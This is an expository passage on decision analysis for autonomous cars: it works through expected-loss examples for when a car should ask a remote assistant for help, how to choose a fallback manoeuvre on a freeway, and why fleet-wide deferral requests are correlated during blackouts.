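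Suppose a car with one passenger is at a dark junction and has a 2% chance of crossing wrongly. If an average error is as bad as delaying one person by 50 minutes, crossing without help has an expected loss of 1 minute. Suppose also that a remote assistant answers in 12 seconds and is wrong 0.5% of the time. Asking then has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 minutes, so the car should ask. If a queue for the assistant lengthens the wait to three minutes, the expected loss from asking rises to 3.25 minutes and the car should cross. The break-even wait is 45 seconds for a single passenger, but it falls to about four seconds if ten more people are stuck behind the car.

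On a freeway, the choice of fallback can matter more than the threshold for triggering it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lane ahead is closed, and that driving into a closed lane causes 500 units of harm on average because people may be working there. Continuing then has an expected harm of 25 units. If stopping in the lane has an expected harm of 30, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, stopping is worse than continuing. Slowing down and moving over might add only 2 units of harm and leave a 1% chance of entering the closed lane, for a total of 7. A developer who considered only a full stop would wrongly conclude that the car should continue.

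Developers also cannot treat deferrals as independent. Cars in one fleet run similar software, so a blackout can make hundreds of them ask for help at once, and one misunderstood road closure can mislead several in a row. The harm from one more request depends on how many cars are already waiting, so a threshold for requesting help that was chosen from isolated test scenes will be too low in a blackout. Each car also needs a second fallback manoeuvre for when no answer comes, and should start it before entering a junction where it could block an ambulance.
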